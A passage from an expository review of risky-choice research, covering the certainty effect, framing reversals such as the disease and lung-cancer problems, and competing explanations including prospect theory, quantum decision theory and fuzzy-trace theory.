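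Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend keeping choices but requiring opposite majorities, because errors of the kind described above can pull a majority towards one half but not past it. By this standard, the 1979 answers are not just noise, because only 35 percent chose the 3,000 in Problem 4. The same calculation for losses implies that about 65 percent should have picked the larger possible loss after the chances were reduced, but only 42 percent did.

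The wider evidence is more mixed. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2023) surveyed 143 experimental designs with 14,909 observations and found the standard effect in 59 percent of the designs, no effect in 30 percent and the reverse effect in 10 percent. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their stricter test to these designs, 41 percent had opposite majorities in the standard direction and 7 percent in the reverse direction. In the data from the 2024 experiment, the two directions were equally common, at 10 percent each.

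The 19-country study does not clearly pass this test either. In every country, more participants chose the larger prize in Problem 4 than in Problem 3, but on average they split almost evenly on Problem 4, so noise could explain most of the shift.

A more permissive model of noise can fit even the 1979 shares. Suppose 65 percent of people truly prefer the 3,000 in both problems and the rest prefer the chance of 4,000. If everyone can choose against their preference up to half the time, and the error rate can differ between problems, the share choosing the 3,000 can be 80 percent in Problem 3 and 35 percent in Problem 4. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that a theory with this much freedom is almost impossible to refute. They simulated choices by people who follow prospect theory and make random errors. The permissive test rejected expected utility theory in 3 of 10,000 simulations, and the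 test for opposite majorities rejected it in 9,727.

### How widely certainty matters

Both sides of this dispute agree that the result depends on the amounts and odds used. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what a person with typical prospect-theory preferences would choose in 3,645 pairs of problems. The common ratio reversal appeared in only 383 of them, and in all of these the sure amount was within 20 percent of the gamble's expected value. In the other pairs, one option was usually so much better that a moderate preference for certainty made no difference. Experimenters will therefore miss most of the effect if they pick the numbers arbitrarily, and will exaggerate its generality if they use only the classic ones.

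McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, explored a much wider range, with 2,102 participants and 20 combinations of probabilities. They combined three choices, as in this example:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $27 for sure | 90% chance of $35 |
| Choice 2 | $27 for sure | 90% chance of $27, 9% chance of $35 |
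| Choice 3 | 10% chance of $27 | 9% chance of $35 |

Expected utility theory requires the same preference in all three choices. If people place extra value on certainty, they should be more cautious in Choices 1 and 2 than in Choice 3, where nothing is certain. Participants' valuations fitted this prediction for probabilities close to those in the classic problems. Across much of the range, however, people were only slightly more cautious in Choice 1 than in Choice 3, and they were less cautious in Choice 2 than in Choice 3. They readily gave up a guaranteed sum for a mixture that would probably pay the same sum but might pay more. The most common individual pattern accounted for only 15 percent of observations. The researchers estimate that about half the variation in valuations came from real differences in preference rather than noise.

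These results are hard to reconcile with a general preference for certainty. Someone with that preference should be especially reluctant to give up a sure $27 for a mixture that might pay nothing. McGranaghan and colleagues suggest instead that people weigh the overall chance of winning something against how much they could expect to win. All the prizes were gains, so the experiment does not test whether certainty makes losses worse.

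The certainty effect also depends on how many times people play a gamble. Someone who plays many times can predict their average winnings fairly well, which should reduce the extra appeal of a sure sum. Earlier research had found that the effect disappears in such decisions. DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016) ran seven new studies with 2,391 participants, reported in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, and found that the effect became weaker but did not disappear.

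### Noise and changes of description

The noise argument is much weaker against Problems 11 and 12. The difference in expected utility between the two options is the same in both problems, so errors of constant size cannot make the share of people choosing each option differ. The same is true of Problem 4 and the two-stage game.

A defender of expected utility theory could reply that people make more errors with one description than with the other. Under the permissive model, such errors could create a gap of at most 50 percentage points between the two shares. The 1979 gap between Problems 11 and 12 was 53 points, though sampling error could account for the extra 3. The 36-point gap in Tversky and Kahneman's dollar version is within the limit. But this defence works only if the wording changes how often people choose against their own preferences, and if many of them choose almost at random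 in one of the two problems.

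## When the same outcome is described as saved or lost

In Problems 11 and 12, the two groups read about different bonuses, so a critic can say that they faced different situations. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman published a pair of problems that differ only in their wording. Respondents imagined that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two public-health programs. One group read the programs' effects described as lives saved, and the other as deaths.

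| | Sure program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved (72%) | one-third chance that all 600 will be saved, two-thirds chance that no one will be (28%) |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die (22%) | one-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will die (78%) |

If exactly 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so the sure program has the same result in both versions. The gamble also has the same results at the same odds. Yet the share choosing the sure program fell from 72 to 22 percent.

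Let $u(n)$ be the utility of $n$ survivors. In both versions, the sure program has a utility of $u(200)$ and the gamble has an expected utility of $\tfrac{1}{3}u(600) + \tfrac{2}{3}u(0)$. Expected utility theory allows a person to choose either program, but requires them to choose the same one both times. If the observed shares held for the whole population, at least half of all people would switch from the sure program to the gamble (72% + 78% − 100% = 50%).

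This argument needs only the assumption that people care how many of the 600 survive. Unlike the argument about the bonus problems, it does not need asset integration, because both groups start from the same situation and there is no earlier payment to add in.

The respondents were students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia, who answered short questionnaires in class. Tversky and Kahneman also found the reversal among university faculty and physicians.

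### Moving the reference point with words

Prospect theory explains this reversal in the same way as the one in the bonus problems. According to Kahneman and Tversky, the reference point in the first version is that the disease kills all 600 people, so every survivor is a gain. In the second version, the reference point is that nobody dies, so every death is a loss.

| | Bonus problems | Disease problem |
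|---|---|---|
| What differs between the versions | the bonus, and the amounts won or lost | the words for the outcomes |
| Reference point when outcomes are gains | 1,000 above initial wealth | 600 deaths |
| Reference point when outcomes are losses | 2,000 above initial wealth | no deaths |
| Result of the sure option | 1,500 above initial wealth | 200 survivors |
| Chance that the gamble gives the best result | one half | one third |

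In both pairs, the reference point is the worst possible result in one version and the best possible result in the other. The curve for gains therefore applies to the first version, and the curve for losses applies to the second.

The 1992 estimates for prospect theory come from choices about money, but they show roughly what the theory implies here. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, the gamble has 0.88 times the value of the sure program, so the person chooses the sure program. When they are described as deaths, the gamble is only 0.81 times as bad as the sure program, so the person gambles. The preference is a little stronger when the outcomes are deaths, whereas at the even odds of the bonus problems it was stronger for gains.

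In the disease problem, 78 percent chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 72 percent chose the sure option when they were described as lives saved. In the bonus problems, the majority for the sure gain was larger than the majority for the gamble on losses. The disease result is only weak support for the theory, because a six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

It is harder to explain why the reference point should move at all. In Problem 12, respondents imagine that they have already received 2,000, so counting from there is natural. In the disease problem, nothing has happened yet in either version. Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that nobody can really gain a life here, since the programs only limit the losses. Someone who counts survivors as gains treats a forecast of 600 deaths as though it had already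 come true.

The reversal is difficult to explain with Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, in which a person's recent expectations set the reference point. Both versions begin with the same forecast. The outcomes are gains in both versions if that forecast sets the reference point, and losses in both if readers instead compare them with the ordinary situation of no epidemic. The theory could explain the opposite choices only if changing a single verb changed what people expect.

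### Survival rates and mortality rates

Wording also affects choices in which neither option is a sure thing. Tversky and Kahneman describe a 1982 study of treatments for lung cancer, which Tversky carried out with Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and Harold Sox. Participants chose between surgery and radiation after reading these figures:

| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Live through the treatment | 90 | 100 |
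| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Radiation is safer at first, but surgery gives a better chance of living for five years. Other participants read the same outcomes stated as deaths. In that version, 10 patients die during or soon after surgery and none die during radiation. After five years, 66 surgery patients and 78 radiation patients have died.

Of the 217 people who read about survival, 18 percent preferred radiation, compared with 44 percent of the 336 who read about deaths. Most people chose surgery in both versions, so the majority preference did not reverse. But if these shares held for the whole population, at least 26 percent of people would switch from surgery to radiation when the figures were given as deaths instead of survival.

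Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10 percent to zero seems like a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90 to 100 percent. A value curve that flattens away from zero has this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that people value numbers of patients with the 1992 exponent of 0.88. Saving the ten patients in 100 who would die in surgery is worth 5.1 when described as 100 survivors instead of 90, but 7.6 when described as no deaths instead of ten. The switch from survivors to deaths also shrinks surgery's advantage after five years from 7.1 to 6.3 and increases radiation's advantage after one year from 4.7 to 5.3. All three changes favour radiation. As in the bonus problems, loss aversion makes no difference to the comparison.

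The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students with statistical training than among patients at a clinic.

### How large the effect is

The disease problem is one of the most often repeated experiments in psychology. Researchers usually report the result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. In Many Labs, a 2014 project in which Klein and colleagues had many laboratories run the same set of experiments, *d* was 0.60. Kühberger converts this to a rise from 36 to 64 percent in the share of people making a given choice. The project combined every laboratory's results, so the estimate does not depend on which results a journal chose to publish.

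Other estimates are similar. In a 2018 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Steiger and Kühberger found an effect of 0.52 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results. In 2022, Im and Chen analysed answers from over 100,000 people in 49 countries and found an effect of 0.61 on a closely related scale. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis gave only 0.31, but it covered a wide variety of framing tasks and did not correct for publication bias.

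These effects are large, but much smaller than the original one. In 1981, the share choosing the sure program differed by 50 percentage points between the versions. In a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies with similar problems, 63 percent chose the sure gain and 41 percent the sure loss, a difference of 22 points. In 2022, Michael DeKay and colleagues varied the topic, amounts, odds and layout in a large study, and the difference averaged about 26 points. The difference in the bonus problems fell similarly, from 53 points in 1979 to 14 among the people who answered both problems in Millroth and colleagues' study.

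Steiger and Kühberger's estimates also varied widely around the average, from 0.16 to 0.91, depending on the design of the task. In their 2025 article *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues note that the effect changes when an outcome is unlikely, or when researchers state it as a percentage of lives instead of a number.

Framing affects moral judgments about as much as it affects risky choices. In a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, McDonald and colleagues (2021) found an effect size of 0.50 in studies where each person saw only one version. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect on moral judgments may be somewhat smaller.

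### Does "200 people will be saved" mean exactly 200?

Everything so far assumes that the two versions describe the same programs. The psychologist David Mandel questioned this in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014). In ordinary speech, a number often gives a minimum. Someone who says they have 20 dollars for a taxi may have 25. Similarly, readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400.

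Suppose a reader expects the true number to be 50 higher than the stated one. The sure program in the first version then saves 250 people, which is better than the gamble's average of 200. Under the sure program in the second version, 450 people die and 150 survive, which is worse than the gamble's average. A person who wanted to save as many people as possible on average would choose the sure program in the first version and the gamble in the second, and these choices would be consistent. The gamble's description is harder to read this way because it gives the outcome for all 600 people in each case.

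Tversky and Kahneman told respondents to treat the figures as exact scientific estimates, which should discourage such a reading. But the instruction applies only to the stated figures. The first version omits the other 400 people, so a reader could still hope that some of them survive.

Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58 percent of participants chose the option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 26 percent chose it when it was described as letting 400 die, a difference of 32 points. With "exactly", the shares were 59 and 43 percent, a difference of 16 points. But each version had only about 38 participants, so the second difference is consistent both with no framing effect and with one as large as before. The drop from 32 to 16 points was not statistically significant.

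In another experiment, Mandel compared people according to how they understood the number. Those who took it as a minimum showed the usual framing effect, while those who took it as exact did not. This is more direct evidence for his explanation, but it doesn't settle whether the reading or the preference came first, because the participants chose their own readings. Someone who already finds the sure program attractive may be more willing to believe that it saves extra people.

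Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test of the word "exactly" with about 98 people per version and still found a strong framing effect. The effect also remained when they measured how strongly people preferred one program, which was the result Mandel had emphasised. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Among 250 students over two years, 63 percent chose to save exactly 200 people and 25 percent chose to let exactly 400 die. This 38-point difference is larger than the one Mandel found with the original wording. Mandel welcomed the replication but disputed parts of it in a separate reply.

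Another way to remove the ambiguity is to describe what happens to everyone. In the first version, 200 people will be saved and 400 will not be saved. In the second, 200 will not die and 400 will die. For many years, researchers generally found that this eliminated the framing effect. But most of those studies were small, with fewer than 100 people choosing between the complete descriptions.

DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, ran a much larger test with 1,697 American adults. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, with the options described either as gains in all four or as losses in all four. DeKay also varied which parts of each outcome the descriptions mentioned. The table shows three of the comparisons, with the descriptions adapted to the original disease problem.

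| Description of the sure option | Gambled when outcomes were lives saved | Gambled when outcomes were deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: "200 saved" or "400 die" | 24% | 48% |
| Complete: both the 200 and the 400 | 25% | 35% |
| Reversed: "400 not saved" or "200 do not die" | 35% | 26% |

The bottom row is what Mandel's explanation predicts. If at least 400 people are not saved, the sure program looks worse than its stated number, and if at least 200 do not die, it looks better. The usual effect should therefore reverse, and it did. However, the effect would also reverse if people simply preferred an option when they read only about its good side. The two explanations make the same predictions for most of the comparisons in the experiment.

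The middle row is harder to explain Mandel's way. These descriptions specify what happens to everyone, so reading a number as "at least" that many adds nothing. Yet the share who gambled differed by 10 points, about two fifths of the standard effect. With 477 people in this comparison, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it did not depend on which option came first.

DeKay also compared versions that mentioned the same parts of each outcome. For example, one version said that 400 people would not be saved and the other that 400 would die. A reader who adds "at least" will add it to both, so that reading cannot favour different choices in the two versions. Of nine such comparisons, including the one with complete descriptions, seven showed a significant framing effect. DeKay concludes that an ambiguity on one side only may be enough to produce a framing effect but is not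 necessary.

It is less clear how much of the ordinary effect comes from ambiguity. Completing the descriptions removed more than half of it, but doing so both rules out the "at least" reading and makes every reader think about the survivors and the dead. Adding "exactly" only rules out that reading, and the effect stayed strong in Simmons and Nelson's experiment. Chick, Reyna and Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect also persisted after they trained participants to fill in the missing half themselves. So the drop in DeKay's experiment probably came more from what people had in front of them than from a misunderstanding of the numbers. One explanation for why that matters is fuzzy-trace theory, in which people compare the general meaning of the options instead of the figures.

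### What a choice of words can tell the reader

Two descriptions can give the same numbers and still convey different information. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, whose work Kühberger summarises, argue that speakers tend to mention a property when there is more of it than they expected. A person who calls a glass half full probably expected it to be emptier, so the listener learns something about the past as well as the amount of water. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

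In the disease problem, an official who says that 200 people will be saved may seem to be recommending the program or hinting that 200 is a good result, while one who says that 400 people will die seems to be warning against it. A reader who acts on these hints will choose differently in the two versions. Under this explanation, exactly 200 people survive in both versions, but the descriptions convey different messages.

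An experiment by Kühberger and Gradl fits this account. When people judged each option separately, the wording affected their opinion of the sure program but had little effect on their opinion of the gamble. The gamble's description always mentions both a good and a bad result, so it gives less of a hint either way. Mandel's explanation predicts the same pattern, because only the sure program's description is incomplete.

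The disease problem leaves readers less to infer than most real conversations do. Both versions give an expected death toll of 600, so a reader doesn't need the verb to learn whether 400 deaths would be better or worse than expected. The reader could still use the verb to infer the speaker's opinion of the program, which the cover story doesn't include.

People who have seen both versions should also depend less on such hints, because they know that someone could describe the program either way. But Kahneman and Tversky write that the reversal persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. People were typically puzzled to learn that their answers conflicted. Even after rereading the problems, they still wanted the sure program in one version and the gamble in the other, and they also wanted to be consistent. Someone who had knowingly followed two different recommendations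 could easily have explained the conflict. However, Kahneman and Tversky give no figures for these observations, and people can pick up a hint without being aware of it.

Telling participants that a coin toss had decided the wording would directly test whether information leakage explains the framing effect. Participants could then infer nothing about the program or the speaker from the wording, which is what Sher and McKenzie require before they count two descriptions as fully equivalent. If the effect disappeared, leakage would be a good explanation for it. If the effect stayed the same, people would have to be responding to something in the words themselves.

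Information leakage may also explain the lung-cancer study. Doctors who present a treatment in terms of deaths may seem worried about its dangers, and radiation causes no immediate deaths. The "at least" reading is less plausible here because the figures are counts out of 100 past patients. A reader who learns that 68 were alive after a year can easily work out that 32 were not.

### Which objections apply to the bonus problems

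Mandel's objection is weak when applied to Problems 11 and 12. A sure gain of 500 leaves nothing out, whereas "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400. The objection could explain the reversal only if respondents took a sure gain of 500 to mean 500 or more, and a sure loss of 500 to mean the same. That would be a strange reading, particularly when the other option gives both an amount and its probability.

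Information leakage is a more plausible explanation, but still a weak one. The stated amounts and odds already tell respondents how much money they could end up with, so a hint about whether 500 is a good result would not help them predict it. The word "loss" also describes a real event in Problem 12, where the respondent gives back part of the bonus, whereas in the disease problem the speaker could have used either verb for the same event.

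Wording can imply advice even when the amounts are exact. Tversky and Kahneman cite studies in which more people chose a sure loss over a larger but uncertain one when researchers called the sure loss an insurance premium. The label suggests that paying is normal and prudent, though it changes neither the amount nor the odds. Problem 12 has no such label, and nothing in its wording implies that people should accept or refuse the loss.

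The bonus problems face a different objection, that the respondents have different histories. Someone who takes the sure option finishes with the same amount in both problems, but in Problem 12 they have had to give something up and may reasonably feel worse about it. Tversky and Kahneman accept that framing can change how people experience an outcome. Whether that feeling should guide the choice is a question about what expected utility theory demands of a rational person.

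For this reason, Kühberger separates the two kinds of problem. When researchers give people money and then let them lose some of it, he calls the change in preference a reflection effect, because the gains and losses are real. He keeps the term "framing" for cases like the disease problem, where only the wording differs. Tversky and Kahneman use "framing" for both, and so assume that the bonus should make no difference. Kühberger's narrower definition doesn't require that assumption.

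Experiments with animals suggest that a difference in past experience can produce the effect without any words. In 2002, Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven. The birds then chose between an option that always gave four pellets and one that gave either two or six at equal odds. Four pellets are a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven, much like the sure total in the bonus problems. Kühberger describes the resulting effect as comparable to the one in people. The starlings could not have misread a number or taken a hint from a speaker. However, they learned their expectations from repeated feeding, while the human respondents only read one sentence about a bonus.

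The size of the stakes also seems to matter for people. In a 2002 experiment, Kühberger and colleagues compared real with hypothetical payments, using small and medium amounts. With medium amounts, people were cautious with gains and gambled with losses. With small amounts, they tended to gamble in both cases, apparently because too little was at stake to worry about. So people might gamble in both Problem 11 and Problem 12 if the stakes were only a few dollars.

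The main objection to the disease problem is that its descriptions are incomplete, and the main objection to the bonus problems is that their histories differ. Neither objection explains both reversals, because the bonus problems are fully described and the history is the same in both versions of the disease problem. A critic therefore needs two separate explanations for very similar patterns of choice. Both explanations could be right, since similar patterns can have different causes and nobody has shown that the same people reverse in both pairs.

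The complete descriptions in DeKay's experiment come closest to answering both objections at once. In the investment scenario, for example, $15,000 was at risk, and the sure option kept $5,000 of it and lost the other $10,000. Everyone began with the same investment, and both versions accounted for all the money. The wording still changed 10 percent of choices across the four scenarios, and the effect was significant in three of them. This is close to the shift Millroth and colleagues found with the bonus problems.

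## Other explanations of the reversal

Prospect theory explains the reversal in two steps. People first ignore the bonus, then prefer a sure gain to a gamble but a gamble to a sure loss. Three other accounts offer a different second step. Quantum decision theory adds a term for how attractive each option feels. In fuzzy-trace theory, people compare the gist of the options and pay little attention to the numbers. The third attributes the pattern to the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth. All three still depend on the first step, because anyone who includes the bonus faces the same choice both times.

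### Utility plus attraction

Yukalov and Sornette's quantum decision theory gives a probability of choosing each option instead of naming a single best one. In a large group, this probability is the share of people who choose the option. It has two parts:

$$p = f + q.$$

Here $f$ is the utility factor, the rational share described earlier, and $q$ is the attraction factor, which represents feelings and biases. The probabilities and the utility factors each add up to 1 across the options, so the attraction factors add up to 0. With two options, the attraction factors are equal in size and opposite in sign.

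The word "quantum" refers to the mathematics, in which a probability splits into an ordinary part $f$ and an interference part $q$. Yukalov and Sornette (2017), in *Quantum Probabilities as Behavioral Probabilities*, say that people are not quantum objects, but they keep the quantum rules because the sum $f + q$ follows from them without being postulated. Yukalov and Yukalova (2026), in *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*, drop the rules because they consider the brain a classical object. They keep the sum as the simplest formula that reduces to rational choice when the attraction $q$ is zero. The choice between these justifications does not affect the explanation of Problems 11 and 12.

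Yukalov and Sornette explain the reversal in their Proposition 9, which has two premises. The first is that all four prospects have the same utility factor, which they derive from the equal-probability condition discussed earlier. The second is that the uncertain gain A is less attractive than the certain gain B, and the certain loss D is less attractive than the uncertain loss C. Subtracting one probability from the other gives

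$$p(B) - p(A) = q(B) - q(A) > 0, \qquad p(C) - p(D) = q(C) - q(D) > 0,$$

because the equal utility factors cancel. More people therefore choose B than A, and more choose C than D.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on the second premise. That premise comes from a definition in the same paper, under which an option is more attractive if it offers a more certain gain or a less certain loss. Once the utility factors are equal, calling B more attractive than A means the same as saying that more people choose it. The definition therefore describes the majority choices of 1979 without explaining them.

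The two halves of the definition are not logically equivalent, because a person who dislikes risk can prefer a sure gain to a gamble and also a sure loss to a gamble. In these two problems, 55 percent of Millroth and colleagues' participants did so. Yukalov and Sornette argue that the halves are equivalent, calling a preference for a less certain loss the "double negation" of a preference for a more certain gain. If they were right, the theory would need only one assumption about attraction, and the choice between losses would follow from the choice between gains.

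In *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory*, Yukalov and Sornette (2015) derive the signs of the attraction factors from risk aversion. They discuss an experiment in which 71 percent of people chose a likely prize of 4 over an unlikely prize of 40, but 67 percent put a higher price on the unlikely prize. They argue that risk aversion affects choosing but not pricing, so the signs switch. The same reasoning fails for Problem 12, where risk aversion would make the sure loss the more attractive option.

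Applying the definition also requires deciding what counts as a loss. Option D is a certain loss only if people ignore the bonus. If they include it, D gives them a certain 1,500, which they would prefer to an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 under the first half of the definition. The theory would then predict that people choose the sure option in both problems.

### The quarter law

The attraction factor also has a predicted size, which the quarter law puts at an average absolute value of 0.25 when nothing is known about the people or the options. In these two problems, each option has a utility factor of 0.5, so its attraction factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 to keep the probability between 0 and 1. If we know only that an option is the more attractive one, its attraction factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and the midpoint is 0.25. The predicted share of people choosing that option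 is therefore 0.5 + 0.25, or 75 percent.

| | Sure gain (Problem 11) | Gamble on losses (Problem 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter law | 75% | 75% |
| Kahneman and Tversky, 1979 | 84% | 69% |
| Tversky and Kahneman, smaller sums in dollars | 72% | 64% |
| Millroth and colleagues, 346 people | 80% | 34% |

The 1979 results fit a true share of 75 percent fairly well. With about 70 people per group, that share would usually produce an observed share between 65 and 85 percent. Both results fall in this range, and their average is 76.5 percent.

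But anyone who knew only which option was more popular could have made the same prediction, since 75 percent is halfway between 50 and 100 percent. *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices* (2016) similarly presents the law as a null hypothesis for when there is no prior information. The law is a sensible default guess, but it does not explain why the majority should be larger in one problem than in the other.

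The last row of the table contradicts the theory more clearly. Only 34 percent of these participants gambled in Problem 12, so the gamble had an attraction factor of −0.16, but the theory requires a positive one. Prospect theory with the 1992 estimates also mispredicts the majority choice here. However, prospect theory allows value functions and decision weights to differ between people, whereas the definition of attraction is the same for everyone.

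### Extending the theory to losses

Yukalov and Sornette had applied their numerical predictions only to gains until 2017, when they extended them to losses by making the utility factor of a losing option inversely proportional to its expected loss. They tested this extension on 14 choices from the 1979 paper. In one of these, Problem 12, both options have an expected loss of 500, so each has a utility factor of 0.5. Since 69 percent of participants chose the gamble, its attraction factor was 0.69 − 0.5 = 0.19.

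They entered Problem 12 as an ordinary choice between losses, without its bonus, and left out Problem 11. The test therefore shows how the theory handles losses, but not how it handles two descriptions of the same final sums.

The extension also replaced the fixed quarter with a formula. The predicted average size of the attraction factor is $(1+\nu)/6$, where $\nu$ is the fraction of choices that are difficult. A choice is difficult if the options' utility factors differ by less than about 1 percent. Nine of the 14 choices were difficult, so the formula predicted an average of 0.274, and the observed average was 0.275. Yukalov and Sornette then examined 91 other choices that 142 people had made twice, about two weeks apart. Only one was difficult, and the predicted and observed averages were both 0.17.

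These matches are less impressive than they look because the formula appears to give half the correct value. It uses a distribution of attraction factors between −1 and 1 but averages over only the positive half, without rescaling. The average absolute value over the whole range is $(1+\nu)/3$, or 0.55 for the 1979 choices and 0.34 for the others. The distribution also includes impossible values. For example, an attraction factor of 0.8 would give an option with a utility factor of 0.5 a probability of 1.3. The simpler argument for 75 percent avoids both problems because it uses only the possible range.

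The average also does not show the signs, which Yukalov and Sornette explain one choice at a time. In Problem 12, they call the sure loss unattractive because it is certain. In a choice between a sure loss of 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, they call the sure loss attractive because it is so much smaller. Most people took the sure loss of 5, but under the earlier definition the less certain loss should have been more attractive.

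### A fixed rule for attraction

Yukalov and Yukalova use a rule that settles the signs in advance. Each option gets a quality score,

$$Q = \sum_i u(x_i)\,30^{\,p_i},$$

and the option with the higher score is more attractive. If the scores are equal, the option with more gains or fewer losses wins. The number 30 comes from an assumption about trade-offs. If someone has a 75 percent chance of a prize, making the prize ten times larger is supposed to compensate exactly for making the chance ten times smaller.

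With linear utility, the scores for the two problems are:

| Option | Bonus left out | Bonus added in |
|---|---|---|
| A: even chance of winning 1,000 | 5,477 | 16,432 |
| B: win 500 | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| C: even chance of losing 1,000 | −5,477 | 16,432 |
| D: lose 500 | −15,000 | 45,000 |

Without the bonus, the rule selects B and C, the majority choices in 1979. With the bonus, it selects the sure option both times. The rule also selects the majority option in all 14 choices from the 2017 analysis, although two of them need the tie-breaker. This improves on explaining gains and losses separately, but the 1979 results had been public for decades when the rule appeared.

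Replacing $p$ with $30^p$ also brings the theory close to prospect theory, because it changes how much each probability counts, much as a decision weight does. An even chance then counts for only 18 percent as much as certainty, so a possible gain looks much worse than a sure gain and a possible loss looks much less bad than a sure loss.

Changing the sure amount in Problem 11 would be a severe test. If the sure gain is 182, the gamble has the higher quality score. The sure gain's utility factor of 0.27 and attraction factor of −0.25 add up to 0.02, so only 2 percent of people should take it. At 183, the sure gain has the higher score, its attraction factor becomes +0.25, and the predicted share jumps to 52 percent. It is hard to believe that half the population would change its choice for one extra pound. A majority should also accept a sure 200, although Kahneman and Tversky report that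 most people value this gamble at between 300 and 400.

Yukalov and his co-authors could reply that 0.25 is an average over many choices and may be wrong in any single one. That would excuse the jump, but then they could no longer count the 75 percent figure for Problems 11 and 12 as a success.

Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, instead fitted the theory to data. Using the 91 choices by 142 people, they estimated the model from the first session and tested it on the second. A version of cumulative prospect theory with random choice supplied the utility factor, and the attraction factor captured an additional aversion to large losses. The combined model did better than the prospect-theory model alone in both sessions. The improvement was small on average and came mostly from options with large losses.

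In this version, prospect theory is now in the "rational" part of the formula and accounts for most of the choices. The attraction factor is no longer a general preference for certain gains and uncertain losses, so the fitted model's success does not support Proposition 9. The lotteries also had no bonus, so the study does not test whether people ignore one.

### Something or nothing

According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, people store the exact numbers but also extract a gist, the simple meaning of an option, and rely mainly on the gist when they choose. The simplest gist distinguishes only between something and nothing.

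In Problem 11, the sure option means "gain something" and the gamble means "gain something or gain nothing". Gaining something is better than gaining nothing, so people take the sure option. In Problem 12, the sure option means "lose something" and the gamble means "lose something or lose nothing". Losing nothing is better than losing something, so people gamble. This explanation needs neither a curved value function nor decision weights.

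Fuzzy-trace theory's explanation of the reversal requires people to leave out the bonus. If they include it, the possible totals are 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, so every outcome leaves them with something. They then have to use a finer comparison, such as more against less, or the numbers themselves. The theory allows for this, but the something-or-nothing comparison can no longer produce the reversal.

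The same idea accounts for part of the certainty effect. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* applies it to the Allais paradox. In the first choice, only the sure million guarantees that a person won't end up with nothing. In the second, both options could pay nothing, so that difference disappears and the larger prize matters more. The idea works less well for Kahneman and Tversky's Problems 7 and 8, because all four options could pay nothing, yet people still preferred the likelier prize when the chances were high and the larger prize when they were tiny. Explaining that shift requires one of fuzzy-trace theory's finer comparisons.

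### Removing and stressing the zero

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that leaving a zero outcome out of the description should weaken a framing effect, and that mentioning only the zero should strengthen it. This is because the zero is what makes the options different in this theory, whereas in prospect theory it adds nothing to an option's value.

Researchers have tested this mainly with versions of the disease problem. DeKay included both changes in the large experiment described earlier. The sure option kept its usual wording ("200 saved" or "400 die"), and only the description of the gamble changed. The examples below use the numbers of the original disease problem.

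| Description of the gamble | Gambled when outcomes were lives saved | Gambled when outcomes were deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: both outcomes | 24% | 48% |
| Zero left out: "1/3 chance 600 saved" or "2/3 chance 600 die" | 37% | 30% |
| Only the zero: "2/3 chance none saved" or "1/3 chance none die" | 11% | 82% |

Leaving out the zero outcome eliminated the usual effect, and the small difference in the opposite direction could be due to chance. Mentioning only the zero outcome increased the effect from 24 to 71 percentage points. Earlier experiments by Reyna and other researchers found the same pattern.

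Prospect theory does not easily explain these results. Its defenders can fairly reply that the theory does not cover incomplete descriptions, because it has no rule for what a reader infers about the missing outcome. But this reply does not explain the large differences in the table.

They are weaker evidence for fuzzy-trace theory than they appear, because removing or stressing the zero also changes how good the gamble sounds. "Two-thirds chance none saved" gives only the bad side, and "one-third chance none die" gives only the good side. The psychologists Tombu and Mandel proposed that people prefer the option whose description is more positive. DeKay scored each description +1 if it gives only the good side, −1 if it gives only the bad side and 0 if it gives both. Like fuzzy-trace theory, this score predicts the usual effect in the first row, none in the second and a larger one in the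 third.

Other work also points to the tone of the words. According to *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*, Wallin and colleagues found that people's choices depended on which option's wording seemed more pleasant. For Problems 11 and 12, this predicts the same choices as the something-or-nothing comparison, because "win 500" sounds better than "win 1,000 or nothing", and "lose 500" sounds worse than "lose 1,000 or nothing".

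A 10-point difference between the gain and loss versions remained even when the descriptions covered everyone's fate, which is a problem for both accounts. None of the three variants of fuzzy-trace theory that DeKay tested predicts this difference, because complete descriptions give each option both a good and a bad side, and the comparisons cancel out. The simple positivity score also predicts no effect.

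A modified score accounted for the remaining effect. It assumes that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less extreme than "no people will be saved", because the first statement leaves some survivors. DeKay estimated the strength of this difference from the data. He devised this version after planning the experiment, which calls for some caution, but it also outperformed the other versions of both accounts on data from an earlier study.

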